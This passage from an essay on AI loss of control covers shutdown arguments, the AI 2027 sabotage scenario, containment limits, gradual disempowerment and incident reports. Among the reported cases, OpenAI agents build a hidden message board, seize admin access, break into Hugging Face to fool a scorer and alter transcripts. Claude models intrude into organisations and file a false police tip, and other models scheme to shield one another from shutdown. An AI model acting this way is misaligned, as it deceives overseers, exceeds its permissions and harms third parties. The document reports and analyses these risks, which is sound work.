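Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that companies would learn from such attempts. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that companies have already seen AIs plan to steal their own weights. The companies found reasons to dismiss each case, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. On this view, the only thing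 preventing an escape is that no model is yet more capable than its developer is prepared for.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect operators to notice an AI's first serious attempt to avoid shutdown too late to stop it. In their view, a smarter-than-human AI would understand its own vulnerabilities better than its operators did, and would hide its plans until it had somewhere else to run. It might run in a rogue state's data centre, or work out how to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. Switching off the original would then achieve little.

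The case is persuasive about companies, which have commercial reasons to explain away a warning. The claim that an escaped AI would go on to win is much weaker. An escaped copy would still need hardware and money, and the replication experiments described earlier succeeded only against weak targets. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it assumes that intelligence can make up for almost any lack of resources, which their opponents dispute.

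### How people lose the chance in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario behind the Washington exercise, gives an unusually precise account of how people might lose control. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses an AI named Agent-4 to do most of its research, including designing Agent-4's successor. In late 2027, researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging work on AI safety and intends the successor to serve Agent-4's aims. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, and a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

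The story then has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and quick fixes make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor becomes the trusted adviser of OpenBrain and the government, and people put it in charge of more and more. The AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigators catch it lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read.

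When the committee meets, Agent-4 has no army and runs in data centres that people can switch off. In the first ending, people lose their influence years before any open conflict because they keep trusting a suspect system. They could still physically reverse the decision for some time afterwards, but the successor now supplies the analysis they would use to decide whether to do so, which makes them steadily less likely to reverse it.

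In AI 2027, the committee has a warning to discuss because researchers caught Agent-4. If they had never caught it, people would have lost their chance to stop it earlier, perhaps when managers decided how much computing power to spend on checking it. AI 2027 does not endorse many of the actions in its happier ending and says that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, so a vote to slow down might not have been enough.

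The scenario is a story, so it cannot show how likely its events are. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timetable, which makes the opening chapters more plausible. But that acceleration is not evidence about whether an AI in Agent-4's position would betray its makers.

### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that people too often treat a superintelligence as all-powerful. It would still have to obey the laws of physics, information and computation, and they propose basing defences on those limits.

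In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. Each time they assume that AIvan has become more capable, they add a defence. They move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Much of this encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but a superintelligence might discover how. Their final defence is a one-time pad, which does not rely on such problems.

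Alice encrypts a message with a one-time pad by combining each letter with a random letter from a secret key as long as the message. An intercepted six-letter text then fits ATTACK and DEFEND equally well, because two equally likely keys would produce it from those words. Seeing the scrambled text C therefore doesn't change the probability of any message M of that length, or P(M | C) = P(M). If the key is truly random and Alice never reuses it, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the text.

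AIvan could still steal the key or persuade Alice to hand it over. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reports that the "AI" often won. Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond that persuasion is never certain to work, that each attempt risks exposure, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. Requiring several approvals helps less if the same argument or threat would work on all of the approvers.

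A more practical objection is that few real systems come close to these limits. Human attackers have already got past air gaps, which isolate a computer from every network. The best-known example is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. Rebuilding a country's infrastructure to a higher standard could take many years, which may be too long if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right.

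Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer their view as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment. They hope to block, delay and expose an AI's actions, which would force it to spend more time and effort and give people more chances to notice. Delay helps only if people use the time to respond, and the officials in RAND's exercise did not know which machines to disconnect.

An AI's physical dependence on people is perhaps a stronger limit than encryption. To survive without people, an AI would need power stations, spare parts and eventually new chips. Until robots can supply all of these, an AI that destroyed industrial society would also destroy its means of survival. It could avoid this problem by keeping people alive and cooperative, so the limit protects better against extinction than against loss of control.

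### Power that people have not handed over

Another reason for doubt is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical. If they are right, an AI could become highly capable long before anyone lets it run a power grid or command an army.

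Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended tasks. They asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result is consistent with METR's finding about AI-designed tests. It is also evidence against a rapid takeover, which would involve many open-ended decisions without a chance to retry.

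The argument from slow adoption works well against scenarios in which people hand over control of everything within a year or two, but less well against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. These companies adopt their own systems faster than anyone else does, and a research agent there may already work on the code that trains its successor, as Agent-4 did. An AI that is skilled at hacking can also break into the computers of hospitals and utilities before they adopt AI, because those computers are already connected to the internet.

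Kapoor and colleagues think precautions are needed even if AI is adopted slowly. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

### Other AI systems as a counterweight

A rogue AI would also have to defeat the other AI systems. Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true, the physical and institutional barriers would eventually fail, and the outcome would depend on whether the other AIs sided with humans or with the rogue AI.

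Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the hopeful version of this idea in a 2019 essay on the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as Hex cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it and be a move ahead. The assumption is that people with equally capable aligned AIs can use an equivalent of any strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence. If those people start with 99% of the world's computing power and money, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence, and the misaligned AI would never gain a decisive advantage.

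Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. One is that people are fragile. They need food, clean air and a working society, while a rogue AI might be willing to destroy all three, so the two sides do not have the same strategies available.

The assumption fails if the other systems are misaligned too. Suppose five companies each run an equally powerful AI, and each AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the companies use the same training methods and so share the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 5. Thousands of copies of a single model provide even less protection, because they share the same weights.

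Even AIs with different makers might help one another avoid shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports on experiments in which models used deception to prevent the shutdown of other models. This is a reason not to use one AI to guard another without further checks, although models may behave differently in a real conflict than in a constructed test.

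People can also remove the counterweight themselves, as the players in the Washington exercise did when they unplugged every server. Leaving powerful AIs running raises the same problem as the hunter/killer AI, which needs enough freedom to win but must not misuse it. A government that could verify that its AIs were trustworthy would have solved much of the original problem.

### The premises on which the sides part

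In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the one in *AI 2027*. The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same rising benchmark because they disagree about what else a takeover requires.

The deepest disagreement is over how much power additional intelligence provides. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around almost any shortage of hardware, money or allies. RAND's researchers and Kapoor and colleagues think that some obstacles can be overcome only with time, physical resources or other people's consent. No experiment tests this directly, since no superintelligence exists. If hardened facilities withstood the best AI hackers of each generation, that would support the second view, though only for systems no more capable than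 those tested.

The second disagreement is over whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Evidence on this is arriving quickly, and Kinniment and colleagues have already found some improvement on tasks that are hard to score. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, or expert reviewers began to accept papers by AI agents, one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeover would weaken.

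The sides also disagree about how independent AI systems would be of one another and whether people would act on an early failure. Someone could accept every claim about rapid progress and still think a takeover unlikely if they expected several differently built AIs to watch one another and a company to shut down a model that tried to escape. The committee in *AI 2027* had the evidence and the ability to shut the AI down, but in one of the two endings it let the AI keep running.

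## Could people keep the power to stop AI and still not use it?

Real decision-makers could have more reasons than the committee in *AI 2027* to keep a suspect system running. Hospitals and banks might be unable to operate without it, investors and users might fight a shutdown order, and it might be unclear who had the authority to give one. People could therefore be physically able to shut the system down and still not do it, which Alfour called the soft point of no return.

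### How a working switch becomes too costly to use

People usually start depending on AI because it is convenient. Suppose a hospital group gives an AI system work that 1,000 employees used to do, such as scheduling operations and checking prescriptions (the numbers in this example are invented). In the first month, managers could switch the system off and go back to the old way of working. If 15% of those employees leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 440 remain after five years, all out of practice. If training a replacement takes two years, a shutdown would then disrupt the hospitals for a long time, even if every manager wanted it.

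The damage from a shutdown also depends on how many organisations rely on the same model. A hospital that lost its AI could send patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital used that model. The more damage a shutdown would do, the stronger the evidence of danger officials need to justify one, and they may not get that evidence in time.

Investors have reasons to resist stopping AI even before anyone depends on it. According to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's initial public offering in November, worth about $81 billion, was the largest on record. These sums indicate how much investors could lose, but they don't show that a frightened government would give way to them.

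A ban on training AI would hurt different people from a ban on running it. As Barnett notes, investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so a ban on training larger models would hurt them at once. Hospitals could keep using the models they already had. Dependence on AI is a much greater obstacle to switching off models already in use than to banning training, and people would need to switch off a model that turned out to be dangerous.

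### Gradual disempowerment

Ordinary competition could also take away people's means of demanding a shutdown, even if no AI sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people influence institutions through their votes and purchases, and also by supplying work that institutions cannot do without. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

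AI could remove the second kind of influence and then weaken the first. Employers would replace workers to match the lower costs of competitors who had already done so. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages, and on AI systems for administration and security, so they would have less reason to listen to the population. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and can more safely neglect their citizens. The losses would reinforce one another, because richer companies would have more influence over politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes would favour further automation.

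Suppose a population in this position wanted to shut down the AI systems. A general strike would achieve nothing if AI did the work, and ministers who no longer needed public support could ignore a protest. The population couldn't make anyone shut the systems down, even though it would still be technically possible.

People might see a catastrophe coming and still fail to prevent it. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a country that restricted AI would fear falling behind. The catastrophe would also come through a series of steps, none of which would look catastrophic on its own.

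The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all essential work. If AI did 90% of a hospital's work, a strike by the people who did the other 10% could still close it. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are strong beforehand.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance. All the feedback loops in the theory make matters worse, but people who lose work and status often organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise more effectively than they did. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, for example,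 may absorb job losses better than the United States, so disempowerment need not be global.

This makes an unopposed decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opponents would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form among people whose incomes depend on AI. Strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early.

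### Political obstacles to a halt

Barnett also rates how far governments could reverse each of the five political obstacles to a worldwide halt.

| Obstacle | How it could prevent a halt | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Society depends on AI, or the public supports it | A halt becomes expensive and unpopular | Difficult to reverse |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restrictions and may use AI to sway opinion | Reversible |
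| States refuse inspection | Rivals cannot confirm that others have stopped | Reversible |
| Nobody is willing to enforce the rules | Cheats expect no serious consequences | Reversible |
| Geopolitics changes | War, or a larger number of independent powers, makes agreement harder | Difficult to reverse |

Company influence may be harder to reverse than this rating implies. In Barnett's own analysis, dependence and company influence make each other worse. A society that relies on AI companies is less willing to confront them, and the companies can encourage it to rely on them more. Barnett also cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

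Inspection and enforcement depend more on what leaders believe. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrict their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish others who cheat. A war between the United States and China would be much worse for a halt, since it could end negotiations and increase the pressure to build more advanced systems.

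Dependence on AI can also make distrust between rivals a greater obstacle to stopping. Suppose a state expects to lose K if it continues with AI, C if it gives AI up, and a further L if it stops but its rival does not. Let q be the probability that the rival also stops. Stopping is better only when C + (1 − q) × L is less than K. If K is 50, L is 100 and C is 10, the state must be more than 60% confident that its rival will stop. If growing dependence raises C to 40, it must be more than 90% confident. Once C reaches 50, stopping is not worthwhile even if perfect inspections make it certain that the rival will stop. K may also rise as AI becomes more dangerous, so the outcome depends partly on whether the danger grows faster than the dependence.

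### Unclear evidence and divided authority

Even if a shutdown were worthwhile, someone would have to order it. Steve Newman argues in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, that whoever had the authority would put off using it. A shutdown immediately harms identifiable people, including customers, shareholders and the decision-maker's own colleagues. It protects everyone from an uncertain disaster, but if it works, no disaster occurs to prove that it was necessary. The decision-maker can usually find a respectable reason to wait for one more test. The delays add up until someone has to decide in a hurry, perhaps too late.

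Newman's main example is the OpenAI board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal power to fire him, but it acted hastily and in secret, and gave no convincing explanation. Senior employees stood to lose multimillion-dollar payouts from a planned share sale. Within days, the board gave in to pressure and Altman returned.

A reader of the essay replied that the board lost because it had no good reason to offer, and that switching off an AI would work if there were a good reason to do it. This may be right about the board, but early evidence that an AI is dangerous could also fail to persuade outsiders, especially if the people who understood the evidence best could not publish it.

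Newman also discusses the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the late evacuation of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. These are all failures, so we can't tell from them how often people hesitate. But on 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, American aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land. The danger was obvious and they had the authority to act. Suspicious behaviour by an AI would be much harder to interpret, and several organisations might share the decision about whether to stop it.

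Whether divided authority delays a shutdown depends on how many of the bodies involved must agree to it. Suppose a company's board, a regulator and a security agency each have a 60% chance of recognising a real danger in time, independently of one another. If all three must approve a shutdown, they order it in only 0.6³, or about 22%, of real emergencies. If any one of them can order it alone, a shutdown happens in 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if each would also wrongly order a shutdown in 5% of safe cases, letting any one of them act would cause needless shutdowns in about 14% of safe cases. A society that depended heavily on AI would find that rate hard to accept.

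Newman would give the shutdown decision to an independent body with clear criteria and regular rehearsals, like the range safety officer who destroys a failing rocket. The proposals also include keeping AI out of critical systems and preventing the economy from relying on one AI design. The last two address the cause of officials' reluctance by making a shutdown less disruptive, so officials would need less proof to order one. They may also be the hardest to maintain, because a capable AI could be most useful in critical systems.

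### What companies and voters have done so far

In August 2025, OpenAI met small-scale resistance from users when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who preferred the old model complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the complaints had delayed its removal by about six months. OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o as an emergency safety measure, so it had little reason to hold firm. The episode shows how quickly a company may give in when the stakes seem low, but it is poor evidence of what a company would do if it feared a catastrophe.

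OpenAI has also given up a product for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The company had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

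This is evidence that a leading company will accept a commercial loss because of its own tests. But no customer yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could keep selling the GPT-6 models it had launched that month. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released it with stronger protections. A worldwide shutdown would leave customers with no such models to use instead.

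Companies can also stop training without a law or treaty. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back certain larger runs for longer while tightening security, and restarted one on 28 August 2026. But the pause covered only part of one company's work, and its rivals were free to continue. OpenAI's 2025 safety rules also let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

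Some employees doubt that such restraint will last. In *Scoop*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders want to stop training new models altogether, and some employees fear executives will put profit first. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and noted that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

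The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these fears are. It is better evidence that the people who know most about the danger may lack the authority to order a halt. The companies have debated keeping their strongest models for internal use. This would prevent the public from becoming dependent on the models, but the companies' own research might, and outsiders would have less chance to notice trouble. As Anthropic told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

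Voters have been willing to refuse AI infrastructure. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B.

These results suggest that the industry's money has not yet made democratic opposition hopeless. They are weaker evidence that voters want to halt AI. Capital B reported that opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company turned away by one town can also build in another. And the voters were mostly refusing something they did not yet have. It would be much harder to vote to close a data centre that ran the local hospital's software.

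### Can political will return?

Alfour accepted that a temporary lack of will is not a point of no return. There is also reason to expect that opinion could change suddenly. Jedlička points out that people act on their interpretation of events, so layoffs could produce a backlash if the public blamed AI, even if AI had not caused them. Mass unemployment or a frightening accident might then bring a government to power that wanted a halt, but that government could take office too late. If the time horizons that METR measures kept growing at their recent pace, they would double 13 times in a four-year term.

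Europe's shift away from Russian gas shows that governments can end a dependence that once seemed politically impossible to end. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments reversed a decades-old policy, and the share fell to 19% by 2024, according to the European Commission. The change was very expensive. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that EU governments had set aside about €650 billion to protect households and businesses during the energy crisis.

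Governments signed a treaty in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, yet coal, oil and gas still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Political will has returned several times since, but it has not been enough. Europe could replace Russian gas because other countries sold gas and it did not need worldwide agreement. Replacing all fossil fuels requires new equipment almost everywhere, and a country that acts alone gets only a small part of the climate benefit.

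Withdrawing one dangerous model is more like replacing Russian gas, since customers can switch to another model. A worldwide order to stop running advanced AI would be more like giving up fossil fuels, and it might have to happen within days. A ban on training falls in between, because people would keep the AI they already had.

AI could also damage the institutions that form political will, a possibility that neither comparison captures. Europe still had working parliaments and independent experts when its governments changed their minds about gas. Chin and colleagues note that a group can lose control by becoming unable to come together and choose goals. A country might reach that state if its citizens got their news from AI systems, its officials could not assess one AI without asking another, and its government no longer needed its people's work or taxes. Most people might privately want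 a shutdown and have no institution that could turn that wish into an order.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to distinguish permanent disempowerment from ordinary reluctance to stop AI. Delegating decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment while people retain effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, political will could still return as of late 2026, since voters can block a data centre and companies sometimes withdraw a model. People may lose the ability to replace AI systems first, because it can disappear through ordinary decisions such as not hiring trainees. Governments could track its decline by periodically requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to operate without AI for a day and recording what fails.

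## Could such a system already be operating undetected?

A government can debate shutting down only the systems it knows about. If a dangerous system were already running undetected, it might already be too late to stop it.

Several prominent warnings that sound like claims of an undetected system are about detected incidents or future risks. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, described three incidents from early 2026, all of which people noticed. One agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while ignoring her orders to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says most people he talks to think AI will escape control before anyone works out how to control it.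 They could be right even if no dangerous system exists yet.

The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* forecasts that groups of AI agents could soon establish themselves on the internet and become very hard to remove, but it doesn't claim that this has already happened. Some advocates of halting AI development say that a dangerous AI may already have escaped, but they give no evidence or probability.

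### Four things that could be hidden

An undetected system could be any of four things, and different people would be in a position to notice each one.

| Case | What it would need | Traces it would leave | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped copy | Weights, chips, and money or stolen access | Large file transfers, unexplained chip use, unusual cloud accounts | Developer, cloud providers, owners of hijacked machines |
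| A secret project | Thousands of chips, electricity, and skilled staff who keep quiet | Chip purchases, power use, heat, leaks | Employees, chip sellers, utilities, intelligence agencies |
| A widely used model with dangerous aims | Aims that survive training and stay hidden in tests | Rare harmful actions, different behaviour when unobserved | Developer, and outside testers with deep access |
| Unauthorised activity inside a developer's computers | Permissions or stolen passwords, and gaps in monitoring | Accounts nobody created, strange network traffic, the agents' own records | Almost nobody except the developer's staff |

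Small models are the cheapest to keep running, so the escaped copies most likely to go unnoticed are also the least dangerous.

The makers of a secret project may have complete control of it, but if they lost that control, outsiders would hear late or never. Unreleased models at well-known companies pose a milder version of this problem. One of them carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

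A widely used model would not need to acquire hardware, because its developer and customers already supply it. The model would have to hide its aims from everyone who tested it, as in the treacherous turn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The company based this partly on tests and partly on general arguments, such as the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model even for research. The tests are weaker evidence if a model can recognise them, and the conclusion covers only models that existed at the time.

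### What happened inside OpenAI

Unauthorised activity inside a developer's computers has already happened on a large scale. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gives the dates.

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Most agents were supposed to work alone, many without internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the server fetch things from the internet for them.

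OpenAI's staff saw parts of this three times before the break-in:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **On 27 June**, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop.
- **On 5 July**, after heavy traffic from the agents had crashed the server, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the known security holes, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

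The people leading the July response did not realise how important the message board was. By 8 July, agents had built a new one out of folder names and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked the attack to its own agents.

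METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The test itself helped cause this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the secret answer they were supposed to find, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

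### Were the agents hiding?

The agents did tamper with some of their own records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small alterations that made an agent appear to have run a different command from the one it ran. But the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and they made little effort to hide from people. They wrote tens of thousands of messages on a server that OpenAI's staff could read. Hugging Face's records showed 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

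The delay therefore had more to do with inattention than concealment. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. That is encouraging, since inattention is easier to fix than skilful concealment, but a system trying to hide might have gone undetected for longer.

A thorough search after the attack still left gaps. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, although they considered those agents often unreliable. They also acknowledged that their data was missing a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

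The agents were far from uncontrollable, because they depended on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could switch off. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models.

Even so, on 29 July the company found one more version still active. Finding it took six extra days, even though the company had full authority over its own machines. Deleting agents may also fail to remove their access. On 19 July, agents running a different model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to become administrators again.

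A research model led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using, also took part. In tests that OpenAI ran afterwards, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. These protections make customers safer, but they also make millions of uneventful conversations weak evidence of what the same model would do without them.

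### How long other incidents went unnoticed

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and none copied itself elsewhere.

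Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this intrusion, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic took more than two months to discover a much smaller incident. On 18 July, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. The instructions had ruled out destructive submissions but not filling in forms.

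Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

| Incident | Began | Developer found it | Delay |
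|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | 12 May | One team around 26 May; full response from 19 July | 2 weeks; 68 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of three Claude intrusions | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | About 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

For comparison, a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to the Palisade Research paper on self-replication described earlier. Such figures leave out intrusions that nobody finds, so they make detection look faster than it is. The table has the same bias because it contains only known incidents.

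Automatic checks can be much faster. In one of the Claude intrusions, the model uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, though 15 real computers had already run it.

Anthropic found the Claude intrusions in its own transcripts, and neither of the two victims it could reach at first had noticed anything. A developer would not receive transcripts from an escaped copy running on someone else's machine, so victims would have to detect it themselves, as Hugging Face did, or a cloud provider would have to notice it.

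Developers cannot count on their own monitoring either, since outside tests have found gaps in it, as Axios reported.

### What silence tells us

Nobody has reported finding an AI system that people cannot stop. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to notice one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that a hidden AI system exists is 1%. Then 100 of 10,000 possible worlds contain one. If such a system escapes notice half the time, people have discovered it in 50 of those worlds. We have not discovered one, so we can rule out those 50. That leaves 50 hidden systems in 9,950 worlds, a probability of about 0.5%. If a hidden system escapes notice 95% of the time, 95 remain in 9,995 worlds, or about 0.95%.

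In general, if p is the prior and m is the chance that a hidden system would have escaped notice, the probability after silence is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

This assumes that nobody would report such a system if none existed.

If such a system could hide perfectly, m would be 1, and silence would leave the estimate at exactly 1%. Because m cannot be greater than 1, silence can never raise the estimate above this prior, so anyone who thinks the probability is 5% needs some other reason. People who say that a clever AI would naturally leave no trace are right that silence is weak evidence against it.

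If no hidden system has been detected, it is less likely that one exists, but any that does exist is more likely to be good at hiding. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible worlds contain a hidden system. In 90 of them the system is clumsy and has a 20% chance of escaping notice, and in the other 10 it hides perfectly. After a period with no detections, 9,928 worlds remain possible, of which 18 contain a clumsy system and 10 contain a perfect hider. The chance that a hidden system exists has fallen from 1% to about 0.28%, while the chance that such a system is a perfect hider has risen from 10% to 36%. The overall chance that a perfect hider exists has barely changed, from 10 in 10,000 to 10 in 9,928.

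Finding no sign of a system is better evidence against one that has been active for a year than against one that escaped last week. If a system had a 10% chance of giving itself away each month, independently of the other months, it would have a 0.9¹², or 28%, chance of going undetected for a year. In practice the months are not independent, since a system that hides well one month probably also hides well the next, so its chance of going undetected for a year would probably be higher than 28%.

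### Where the prior should come from

The absence of any sign of such a system may not change the estimate much, so the answer depends mostly on the prior probability that one exists. The best guide to that prior is what the strongest known systems can do. A system with unlimited skill would be more likely to go undetected, but its prior probability should also be lower, because it would have to be far more capable than anything people have observed.

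METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of the report, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust if people actively tried to shut them down. The July incident fits this description, since the agents did a great deal without permission but stopped when OpenAI stopped the machines.

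Models have improved quickly since March, so the finding is a weaker guide to systems running in December. The strongest models are unreleased, and outsiders know little about them. Both are reasons to choose a higher prior than the public evidence alone suggests. But a hidden system would have to be much better than the July agents at surviving without its developer's computers. The developer's staff would also have to have missed that improvement or kept it secret.

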